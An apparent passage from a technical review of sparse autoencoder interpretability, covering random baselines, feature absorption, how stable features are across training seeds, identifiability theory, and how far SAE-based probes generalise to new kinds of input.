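| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| No information | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automatic interpretation, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Descriptions of the baselines' features include "terms related to measurements and quantities".

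Korznikov and colleagues conclude from these results that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. They compare baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing with the trained SAE's 0.72 on both, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder in the table was also only partly random, because its directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. When the directions were drawn uniformly from all possible ones, its explained variance fell to 0.430.

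The trained SAE scores 0.22 higher on editing than an edit that does nothing (the last row of the table), while the frozen decoder scores only about 0.05 higher. On another model, Llama-3-8B, one baseline failed completely, with zero explained variance and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Similar editing scores on that model mainly show that the test barely distinguishes a trained SAE from a failed baseline.

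In probing, by contrast, the frozen decoder closes most of the gap between chance and the trained SAE's score. Part of the remaining gap may be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the standard tests on a public SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, changing only the test's random seed. Single-feature probing scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues averaged only three training runs. In their significance tests, trained SAEs beat the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that trained SAEs and baselines perform equally well, since three runs can reveal only fairly large differences.

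Some tests can't be used to identify a good dictionary. Chanin built an SAE from the true features of an artificial data set and gave it the exact codes. This perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on Spurious Correlation Removal, a test of how well one can remove a classifier's bias by switching features off. Probing was more useful, but nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on its easiest version, even though their dictionaries differed a lot in quality. Schmidt and Lipson's published score had a similar problem, because every formula passed it.

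### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE, but it has a good deal of room to learn. A dictionary direction of length 1 can take the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

where r is its random starting direction and f is any direction at right angles to r, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It keeps the required similarity of 0.8 with r and has a similarity of 0.6 with f. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction typically has a similarity of only 0.02 with any given feature.

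Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't learn true features. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within the allowed distance of any of the 73,728 starting directions. The calculation rules out a similarity of 0.8 with the feature, but not one of 0.6. Their conclusion that the baseline works through "vanishingly small adjustments" therefore doesn't follow.

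They also tightened the constraint to require a similarity of 0.95, which leaves a learned component of at most 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, and the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. Fixing the same random directions completely lowered them further, to 0.430 and 0.562. Both drops were larger in this last step, which suggests that much of the performance depended on the small learned components.

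Single-feature probing scores stayed between 0.64 and 0.67 throughout. Both this test and automatic interpretation depend only on when features are active, which the encoder learns freely when the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen. The frozen encoder is therefore the better null baseline for these two tests. It did much worse on interpretation, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

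A more demanding task can clearly separate trained SAEs from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE codes to find matching items, for example in formal mathematics or between languages. The researchers replaced the encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random one did worse than the raw activations on every main task. Korznikov and colleagues describe their own results as a criticism of current tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, so this isn't a direct reply to them, but it shows that at least some SAEs learn something that random directions don't supply. Other work, such as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), has also begun to use random-decoder SAEs as controls.

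### Features of an untrained network

Another test is to randomise the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the weights from before training, and also made random copies in which each set of weights kept its original mean and variance. They trained SAEs on all of these, sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe and test them.

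In many settings, the interpretation scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, and the difference shrank as the models grew. As a control, the researchers gave the trained network a new random vector each time a word appeared, even if it had appeared before. Interpretation scores then fell to about chance.

The control suggests where the features of a random network come from. A random network still receives text, and each word normally enters it as the same vector every time. Suppose an input x is 0.8 times a direction f₁ plus 0.5 times a direction f₂. If a layer multiplies x by a random table of weights W, the result is

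Wx = 0.8(Wf₁) + 0.5(Wf₂)

which is a sum of two new directions with the old strengths. The layer has learned nothing, but an SAE can still recover which parts were present. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks may preserve this sparse structure through such steps or even strengthen it.

Most of the example features from random networks respond to a single word or part of a word, such as "trainers", "small" or "tasks". One feature's strongest examples contained "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A language model generated the description "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", but the feature responds to the letters "Stark", not to that meaning.

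Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Only trained networks had features that responded to many different words and still scored well. Averaging the scores over all features hides this difference because single-word features are the easiest to describe.

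*Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion, includes a second-hand report that other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the particular method of automatic interpretation. This is compatible with the position of Heap and colleagues, who don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks.

A high interpretation score therefore shows that a short description can predict when a feature will be active. It doesn't show that the network learned the feature in training or uses it. The score still carries some information, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features which reappear when the seed changes tend to score higher.

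### Features that sparsity distorts

Even when the network contains the right features, training an SAE to be sparse can reward the wrong ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seems to mean "starts with S". It activates on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" activates instead, and its direction contains a small "starts with S" component, a pattern the researchers call absorption. The component is about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature is about five times as strong on this word, so the component contributes a similar amount. When the researchers removed this component, switching off the "short" feature no longer affected how well the model could name the first letter.

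Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Suppose that 20% of inputs contain p alone, 5% contain both, and none contain c alone.

| | Correct dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | p and c | p and p + c |
| Code for p alone | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Code for p + c | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
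| Average penalty | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the absorbing one has a lower penalty, partly because p + c is longer than 1. If the SAE's directions must have length 1, the code for "short" becomes √2 and the penalty becomes 0.271, which is still below 0.30. Chanin and colleagues prove that, with unrestricted lengths, the penalty falls steadily as more of p moves into the other direction. A small SAE they trained on artificial features of this kind learned the absorbing dictionary.

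They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. An automatic interpretation test would probably miss absorption because the feature's strongest examples are words beginning with S, and few of the 50 random passages that don't activate the feature would contain "short".

Another distortion is hedging, which Korznikov and colleagues list among the known problems and credit to Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso. It affects SAEs that have too few directions for features that tend to occur together. With the same p and c but only one direction, an SAE that uses p loses c in 5% of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting the direction to 0.97p + 0.23c lowers the error to 0.038, but the SAE then adds a little "short" to every word that begins with S. Hedging thus puts some of the specific feature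 into the general one's direction, the reverse of absorption. Because hedging lowers the reconstruction error, it can happen without any sparsity penalty.

Setting L0 too low also favours wrong directions. Suppose two features, a and b, are at right angles, and a appears alone in 20% of inputs, b alone in 20%, and both together in 10%. A TopK SAE that can use two directions per input can learn a and b and make no error. If it can use only one, the correct dictionary loses a feature whenever both are present, for an average error of 0.10. Replacing b with 0.92b + 0.38a reduces the error to 0.059. The wrong dictionary fits better even though the SAE has enough directions for both features and they occur together only slightly more often than chance.

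When L0 is too high, features may instead be active on inputs where they don't belong. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter tests, SAEs with a low L0 had few false alarms but missed many words, and those with a high L0 did the reverse. The best overall results came at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second, though the best L0 varied by letter.

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to the right L0, since it usually keeps falling as L0 rises. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether rare features stayed active when the text was paraphrased. The features stayed active 64.5% of the time with 32 features allowed per input and 49.7% with 128, although reconstruction had improved. Some of these features may track particular wordings, which a paraphrase changes, but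 that wouldn't explain why the percentage fell as the limit rose.

### How far the comparison with equations goes

Absorption is much like the tie on the unit circle, where x² + y² always equalled 1, so SINDy could drop it from the law without losing accuracy. In text, "short" always begins with S, so an SAE can drop the separate "starts with S" feature on that word. In both cases sparsity favours the shorter description. Data from an orbit of a different radius would show that the SINDy law is false, but more text can't distinguish the SAE's two descriptions, because "short" begins with S wherever it appears.

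A good fit is also weaker evidence for an SAE than for an equation. SINDy used four coefficients to describe 5,000 rates of change of the oscillator. An SAE with an L0 of 160 uses 160 new numbers for each activation vector of 2,304 numbers, and can apply them to any 160 of 73,728 directions. This freedom helps explain how even a completely random dictionary reached an explained variance of 0.43.

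A random column in the hare equation amounts to a false claim about what drives the hares, and new data can refute it. But random directions in a dictionary can still describe a vector correctly, as almost any set of axes can. The mistake comes later, when somebody names a direction and concludes that the network uses it.

The features of random networks are more like the turbulence closures than like O'Brien's random columns. Jakhar and colleagues kept finding the constant 1/12 in different flows because it came from the averaging, not the turbulence. Similarly, the "Stark" feature reflects a real pattern in the text, not something the network learned. Fluid researchers could derive the 1/12 on paper, so they knew what to discount. No such derivation exists for a language model, so researchers have to train an SAE on a randomised copy of the network to find out which features the text alone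 would produce.

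## Do two training runs find the same features?

Researchers can also retrain the SAE on the same network and text with a different random seed. A feature that appears in only one of the two dictionaries depends partly on the seed.

SINDy has no random start, so it returns the same law every time it runs on the same data with the same settings, even when several laws fit equally well, as they do for a single soliton. Two SAEs trained from different random starts can learn different features when several sets of features fit equally well.

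### Features that always appear together

Suppose a network has two true features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), that always occur together at equal strength. Every activation vector is then a multiple of (1, 1). The correct dictionary reconstructs these vectors perfectly with an L0 of 2, and a single merged direction, (0.707, 0.707), does so with an L0 of 1. For the vector (1, 1), the code's entries sum to 2 with the correct dictionary and 1.41 with the merged direction. Both sparsity measures therefore favour the merged direction over the true features.

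The mistake becomes visible when the first feature appears alone. The input is then (1, 0), and the best weight on the merged direction is 0.707, which gives a reconstruction of (0.5, 0.5). The error, (0.5, −0.5), has half the squared length of the input.

An SAE that uses two directions for every input can reconstruct (1, 1) from many different pairs. The directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), each with a weight of 0.714, also add up to (1, 1), as does any other pair with one direction on each side of the diagonal, given suitable weights. Two seeds could therefore lead to different pairs, both with perfect reconstruction. If the SAE can use only one direction per input, every seed leads to the merged direction, so the runs agree completely on a wrong answer.

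Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) name these two properties in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. A model is statistically identifiable if training it repeatedly on unlimited data gives the same representation each time, up to harmless changes and a small error. It is structurally identifiable if that representation consists of the components that generated the data. The merged direction is statistically but not structurally identifiable. Researchers can test statistical identifiability by retraining, but they can confirm structural identifiability only if they know the true features. Retraining can still provide evidence against structural identifiability, because two different dictionaries can't both be the true one.

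### How many features come back?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they matched features between runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the dictionary directions and once on the encoder directions, and called a feature shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

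Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on a layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Training more SAEs turned up matches for more features, but slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them were still missing from the other eight.

Shared features had better automatic interpretation scores on average, but some unshared features were easy to interpret too. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only that SAE would probably have missed the country-name feature.

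A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. It is still a generous standard, because the merged direction has a similarity of 0.707 with each of the true features and would count as a match for either one despite missing half of it.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Position*, they argue that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs, and that good training can achieve it. They measure consistency by the average similarity of all paired dictionary directions, ignoring sign. It was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M.

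An average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the features were shared. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the other half 0.62, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 threshold. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, all of them would pass. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting the average similarity, the share of features above 0.7, and the share that meets Paulo and Belrose's stricter criterion.

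Measurement does not fully explain the difference between the two studies. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so most features had a recognisable partner. Song and colleagues used a dictionary half as large as Paulo and Belrose's on the same model, trained it on a different part of the network, and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency.

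Training runs with larger dictionaries share a smaller proportion of their features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched across seeds in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768, although the largest also allowed twice as many active features per input. Paulo and Belrose found that enlarging the dictionary and allowing more active features both reduce the overlap, while longer training increases it.

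Song and colleagues explain part of the size effect with artificial data. They gave an SAE 160 directions for 80 true features. The similarity between the true features and their best matches in the dictionary was 0.95, but the similarity between dictionaries from two runs was only 0.77. Each run had found nearly all the true features, but nothing made its 80 leftover directions match those of the other run. With 80 directions for 800 true features, similarity fell to 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs.

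Song and colleagues also cite a theorem under which sparse codes determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions. It requires perfect reconstruction, a dictionary that gives every sparse code a different output, and a suitable set of inputs. For a dictionary of d features with k active, the theorem uses a set of k × C(d, k)² inputs, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. With d = 16 and k = 3, that is 3 × 560², or about 940,000 inputs. Their test of this size used 50,000, and the TopK SAE still reached a similarity of 0.97 with the true features. With 16,384 features and only two active, the set would have 3.6 × 10¹⁶ inputs. So the theorem shows that a large dictionary can be identifiable in principle, but no real training run comes near its conditions.

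Song and colleagues use agreement between runs as a practical proxy for recovering the true features, because the two were correlated in their artificial data. The merged direction is a counterexample, since its similarity between runs is 1 but its similarity with the true features is 0.707.

### Larger dictionaries combine features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) changed the size of the dictionary instead of the seed, to test whether a large dictionary contains the same features as a small one, only in finer detail.

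Their first method, stitching, moves features from one SAE into another. They added single features from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768 and measured the change in reconstruction error. Features without a similar direction in the smaller SAE mostly reduced the error, so they carried new information. One such feature, for the phrase "make sure", had a similarity of only about 0.3 to its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE. Features with a close counterpart mostly increased the error, because the combined SAE then added the same information twice. Replacing the counterpart instead of keeping both solved this. By the 0.7 similarity threshold, 657 of the 1,536 features were new.

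Some features in the larger SAE resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features describes a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can hold every combination and needs only one active feature, so it is sparser, but its features are less basic. Blue things are often not square in this example, so an SAE can merge features that don't always occur together. It only needs a dictionary with room for the combinations.

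To look for such combinations in practice, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of the first. It described each of the 49,152 directions using about four of 2,304 new ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

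The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they don't fully describe "Einstein". They also come from another SAE, with its own size and seed, so they may be no more basic than the features they replace. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the basic units, and suggest trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

### The same dictionary with different codes

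Most of these comparisons are between directions. But people name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, so the codes need to agree too. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and still produce different codes.

Their proof builds a dictionary with too many directions in one plane. Take these four:

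d₁ = (1, 0)
d₂ = (0, 1)
d₃ = (0.894, 0.447)
d₄ = (0.447, 0.894)

The vector (1, 1) equals both d₁ + d₂ and 0.745d₃ + 0.745d₄. Both codes have two active features and no error, but they share no active features. One encoder could use the first pair and another the second. A penalty on the size of the code would favour the second pair, but a TopK SAE has no such penalty.

The restricted isometry property, under which every small group of directions is nearly orthogonal, would rule this out but is impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues relax it to an approximate restricted isometry, which covers only groups that occur in the data. They take two inputs and check the group of all features active on either. For each direction in the group, they sum its squared overlaps with the others, then average these sums over the group. For d₁ and d₃ alone, the result is 0.894², or 0.8. For 80 random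 directions in 768 dimensions, it would be about 79/768, or 0.10. An ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.183.

They then prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign, if both satisfy this condition, reconstruct their inputs well and have sufficiently varied codes. The remaining differences shrink to zero with the reconstruction error. (When they later formalised the argument in the proof language Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that one assumption about variety was too weak, and replaced it.)

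The variety they need includes a richness condition. When two inputs are drawn at random, every feature must have some chance of being the only active feature they share. For every pair of features, there must also be some chance that one input contains the first, the other contains the second, and the inputs share nothing. So no two features can always occur together, because inputs that shared one would also share the other. The condition also fails if one feature always brings another with it, even when the reverse isn't true. For example, two texts that both contain "short" also share "starts with S", so "short" can never be the only feature they share.

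However, the condition applies to the SAE's own codes, not to the true features. If an SAE has merged two features into one direction, its codes may easily satisfy the condition. The theorem can therefore establish statistical identifiability, but Nelson and colleagues say they can't claim to recover the true features.

Based on this theory, they changed the TopK SAE in three steps. They allowed negative weights in the code, added a penalty for overlapping directions, and replaced the encoder with one that refines the code five times. They call the version with the first two changes iSAE, for identifiable SAE. The table gives the average similarity of paired directions and the overlap between the codes, which is the number of features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. Each code had 40 active features.

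| | Directions, artificial data | Codes, artificial data | Directions, Pythia-160M | Codes, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative weights | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Plus overlap penalty (iSAE) | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Plus refining encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On artificial data, the full set of changes makes the SAE almost perfectly stable. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TopK, because the true features had both positive and negative strengths. An SAE without negative weights needs 8,192 directions to represent them, and the TopK SAE had 4,096.

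On Pythia-160M, two ordinary TopK SAEs agreed on about 23 of the 40 active features, although their directions were fairly similar. Allowing negative weights raised this to about 31, but the other two changes lowered it again. As intended, the penalty reduced the overlap measure to 0.114, close to the value for random directions, but this didn't help the encoder. The refining encoder had the lowest reconstruction error and the least stable codes. On DINOv2, a network that processes images, iSAE gave the best result, raising the overlap between codes from 0.519 to 0.585. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mostly from difficulties in training. The theory works well in the artificial setting but explains only part of what happens in real networks.

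### Which features are unstable?

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a direction whose similarity to it was 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at around 8% after ten billion tokens.

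The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and more of their descriptions mentioned fragments of words (39% against 11%). Switching them off also harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than switching off stable features, although Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. Song and colleagues also found that rarer features were less consistent on Pythia-160M, where the average similarity between paired features rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common.

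Features that don't reappear individually may still occupy the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues built a 32-dimensional artificial example of this, in which 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 more lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but directions in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many different sets of directions describe the same plane.

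In GPT-2, the main directions of the unstable features in one run also accounted well for the unstable features in other runs, which supports the idea that the SAEs describe a common region in different ways. But the region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, or more than 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable features. Finding such a large region in several runs is weaker evidence than finding the same plane would be, and Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

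Stability also passes a test that automatic interpretation failed. When they trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed.

Stability can't be the only goal, because a design could be very stable by making the same mistake each time. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones at an L0 of 62, but their explained variance was 0.833, against 0.892 for TopK at an L0 of 64. Paulo and Belrose also found the penalised SAEs more stable than TopK. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M, where many rarely active features lowered the average for the standard SAE. In their artificial data, TopK was also much better at finding the true features.

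Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, they could identify the stable one about 87% of the time using six statistics, compared with 61% using activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded directions were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. A crowded direction might have passed the threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so they also compared when matched features were active. The activations of stable features and their partners had a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had almost no correlation, so for these features, at least, agreement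 between directions went together with agreement between codes.

### More data, with diminishing returns

More training data is one possible remedy for unstable features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAEs. Other standard scores, including automatic interpretation and causal editing, rose in some cases and fell in others.

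The features themselves took longer to settle. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict definition rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. If a feature only had to have the same partner by encoder and by dictionary, with no minimum similarity, 67% qualified even at 5 million. Such partners can be quite different. In one pair, the small SAE's feature was about cancer and other medical topics, and the reference feature was about mathematical expressions and code.

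These figures may be higher than they would be for SAEs trained with different seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random numbers.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same features as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique. More data can bring an SAE closer to a unique best dictionary, but it can't make the best dictionary unique. In the merged-feature example, adding more multiples of (1, 1) wouldn't break any of the ties.

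### Is a useful dictionary enough?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly recommends presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition. Song and colleagues reply that a stable decomposition is more useful because researchers can reuse their descriptions of features and replicate each other's findings.

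Whether two runs find the same features seems to matter little for classifying text. The four SAEs in Nelson and colleagues' table differ widely in stability, but classifiers built on a few of their features had accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909 on Pythia-160M. Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs also did about as well as the reference at single-feature classification with 5 million tokens. Such tests are easy, since SAEs with random parts can also do well on them. But a user can check a classifier on new labelled examples whichever dictionary it uses.

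Editing a network is more demanding. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this on two image-processing networks. It removes one feature's contribution from a layer, records the change in the network's output, and repeats this with the matching feature from another seed. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when the researcher shuffled the matches.

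The same comparison at the edited layer shows why similar directions are not enough. There, the relative error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the similarity of the two directions, ρ the similarity of their activity across the image, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. Two identical directions of equal strength have an error of 0.4 if ρ is 0.8, which is over the limit of 0.25. If c is only 0.7, the error can't be less than 0.51, even with perfectly matching activity. Many pairs that count as shared in other studies would therefore fail.

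An edit made with one SAE can still do what its user wants, and the user can measure the result directly. But the effect of removing a feature often doesn't justify a claim about the network that should hold for any SAE. Results that combine several features may be safer. *CircuitSteer* (2026) averages the directions of many features to change a model's behaviour. With new example texts, the selected connections between features overlapped only moderately, but the averaged directions had similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. This is only indirect evidence about seeds, because the test didn't involve retraining the SAEs. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physical equations, reports that only 1–2% of features matched across SAE seeds, but argues that its findings about where concepts act still hold.

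The pragmatic reply is weakest for claims that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of features could help verify that a model will never lie. A search through one dictionary can't support such a claim if many features appear only in some runs. If a relevant feature appeared in a quarter of runs, independently each time, one SAE would have a 75% chance of missing it, and nine SAEs would have about a 7.5% chance of all missing it. Training with more seeds wouldn't reveal a feature that every run merges with another.

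## Do sparse features hold outside the data they were learned on?

If an SAE has one direction for two features that always occurred together in its training text, the error shows up only in new text where one appears without the other. SINDy's short law for the unit circle similarly failed at radii that the data didn't include.

Researchers can test whether a feature still means the same thing on unfamiliar inputs, and whether the larger network still works when it runs on the SAE's output instead of its own activations. An SAE may do well on one test and badly on the other.

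### New kinds of input

Most tests of features on new inputs use probes. An ordinary linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the whole activation vector. An SAE probe uses only a few entries of the SAE's code. SAE researchers hoped that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would pick up fewer accidental patterns, much as SINDy's developers expect short equations to extrapolate better.

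Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks with the language model Gemma-2-9B. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. For each task, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on the model's activations and kept whichever did best on validation data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes, which are classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features, among the options. With plenty of data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not raise the average score with scarce or unbalanced data either.

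Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the kind of input for eight tasks, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the raw activations generally performed better on the changed inputs than the SAE probe. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on this task in English, but only 0.64 on French translations. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was weaker in all of them and inactive in French.

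The feature's description was "mentions of living rooms". The feature may detect the English words well, in which case only the description is wrong. Researchers can't tell from English examples alone whether a feature tracks a concept or its English wording, just as Kepler couldn't tell from data on the Sun's planets that his constant depended on the star.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract property, whether a question can be answered from the information available. They used 2,000 reading-comprehension questions to find features that detect this property among the 131,000 in an SAE for Gemma 2. On other questions from the same collection, the best single features were right about 80% of the time and a linear probe about 90%. They then tested the same features and probe on other material. In one set, the network had to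 complete equations such as n × t when given values only for n and u. In another, it had to give the age of a famous actor or an invented one.

Some of the best features matched the linear probe on similar short passages, and both methods did well on the equations. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions, while the linear probe did badly on the actors. The linear probe's accuracy on new material depended heavily on which 2,000 questions it was trained on.

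When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a feature with an accuracy above 80%. The SAE therefore had useful features for every kind of material, but a search on reading comprehension didn't find them. Combining up to five features didn't help on new material either. The features found by searching each dataset have limited practical value, because finding them requires labelled examples of the new material, and someone who has those can train a new probe instead.

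Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a clearer gap in 2025. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, including some with jailbreaks (additions designed to get past a model's refusals). They then tested the probes on other datasets with different jailbreaks, and on harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction. The linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 even on these unfamiliar requests. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features fit it and also worked on new examples of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team had expected sparse probes to do better than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests, and after this and other negative results it made SAE research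 a lower priority.

The comparison slightly understates what the SAE contributed. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Removing such clues from the data helped the linear probe too.

Marks, an interpretability researcher, objects that even a perfect SAE might fail this kind of test, because what people label "harmful" may depend on many of the network's features and a probe limited to a few would miss part of it. Marks thinks it would be fairer to let people choose the probe's features using their understanding of them. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, having a language model rank eight features by relevance. On two tasks, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on changed inputs by 0.024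 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen when the inputs changed. The objection also doesn't apply to the "living room" feature, which failed on its own.

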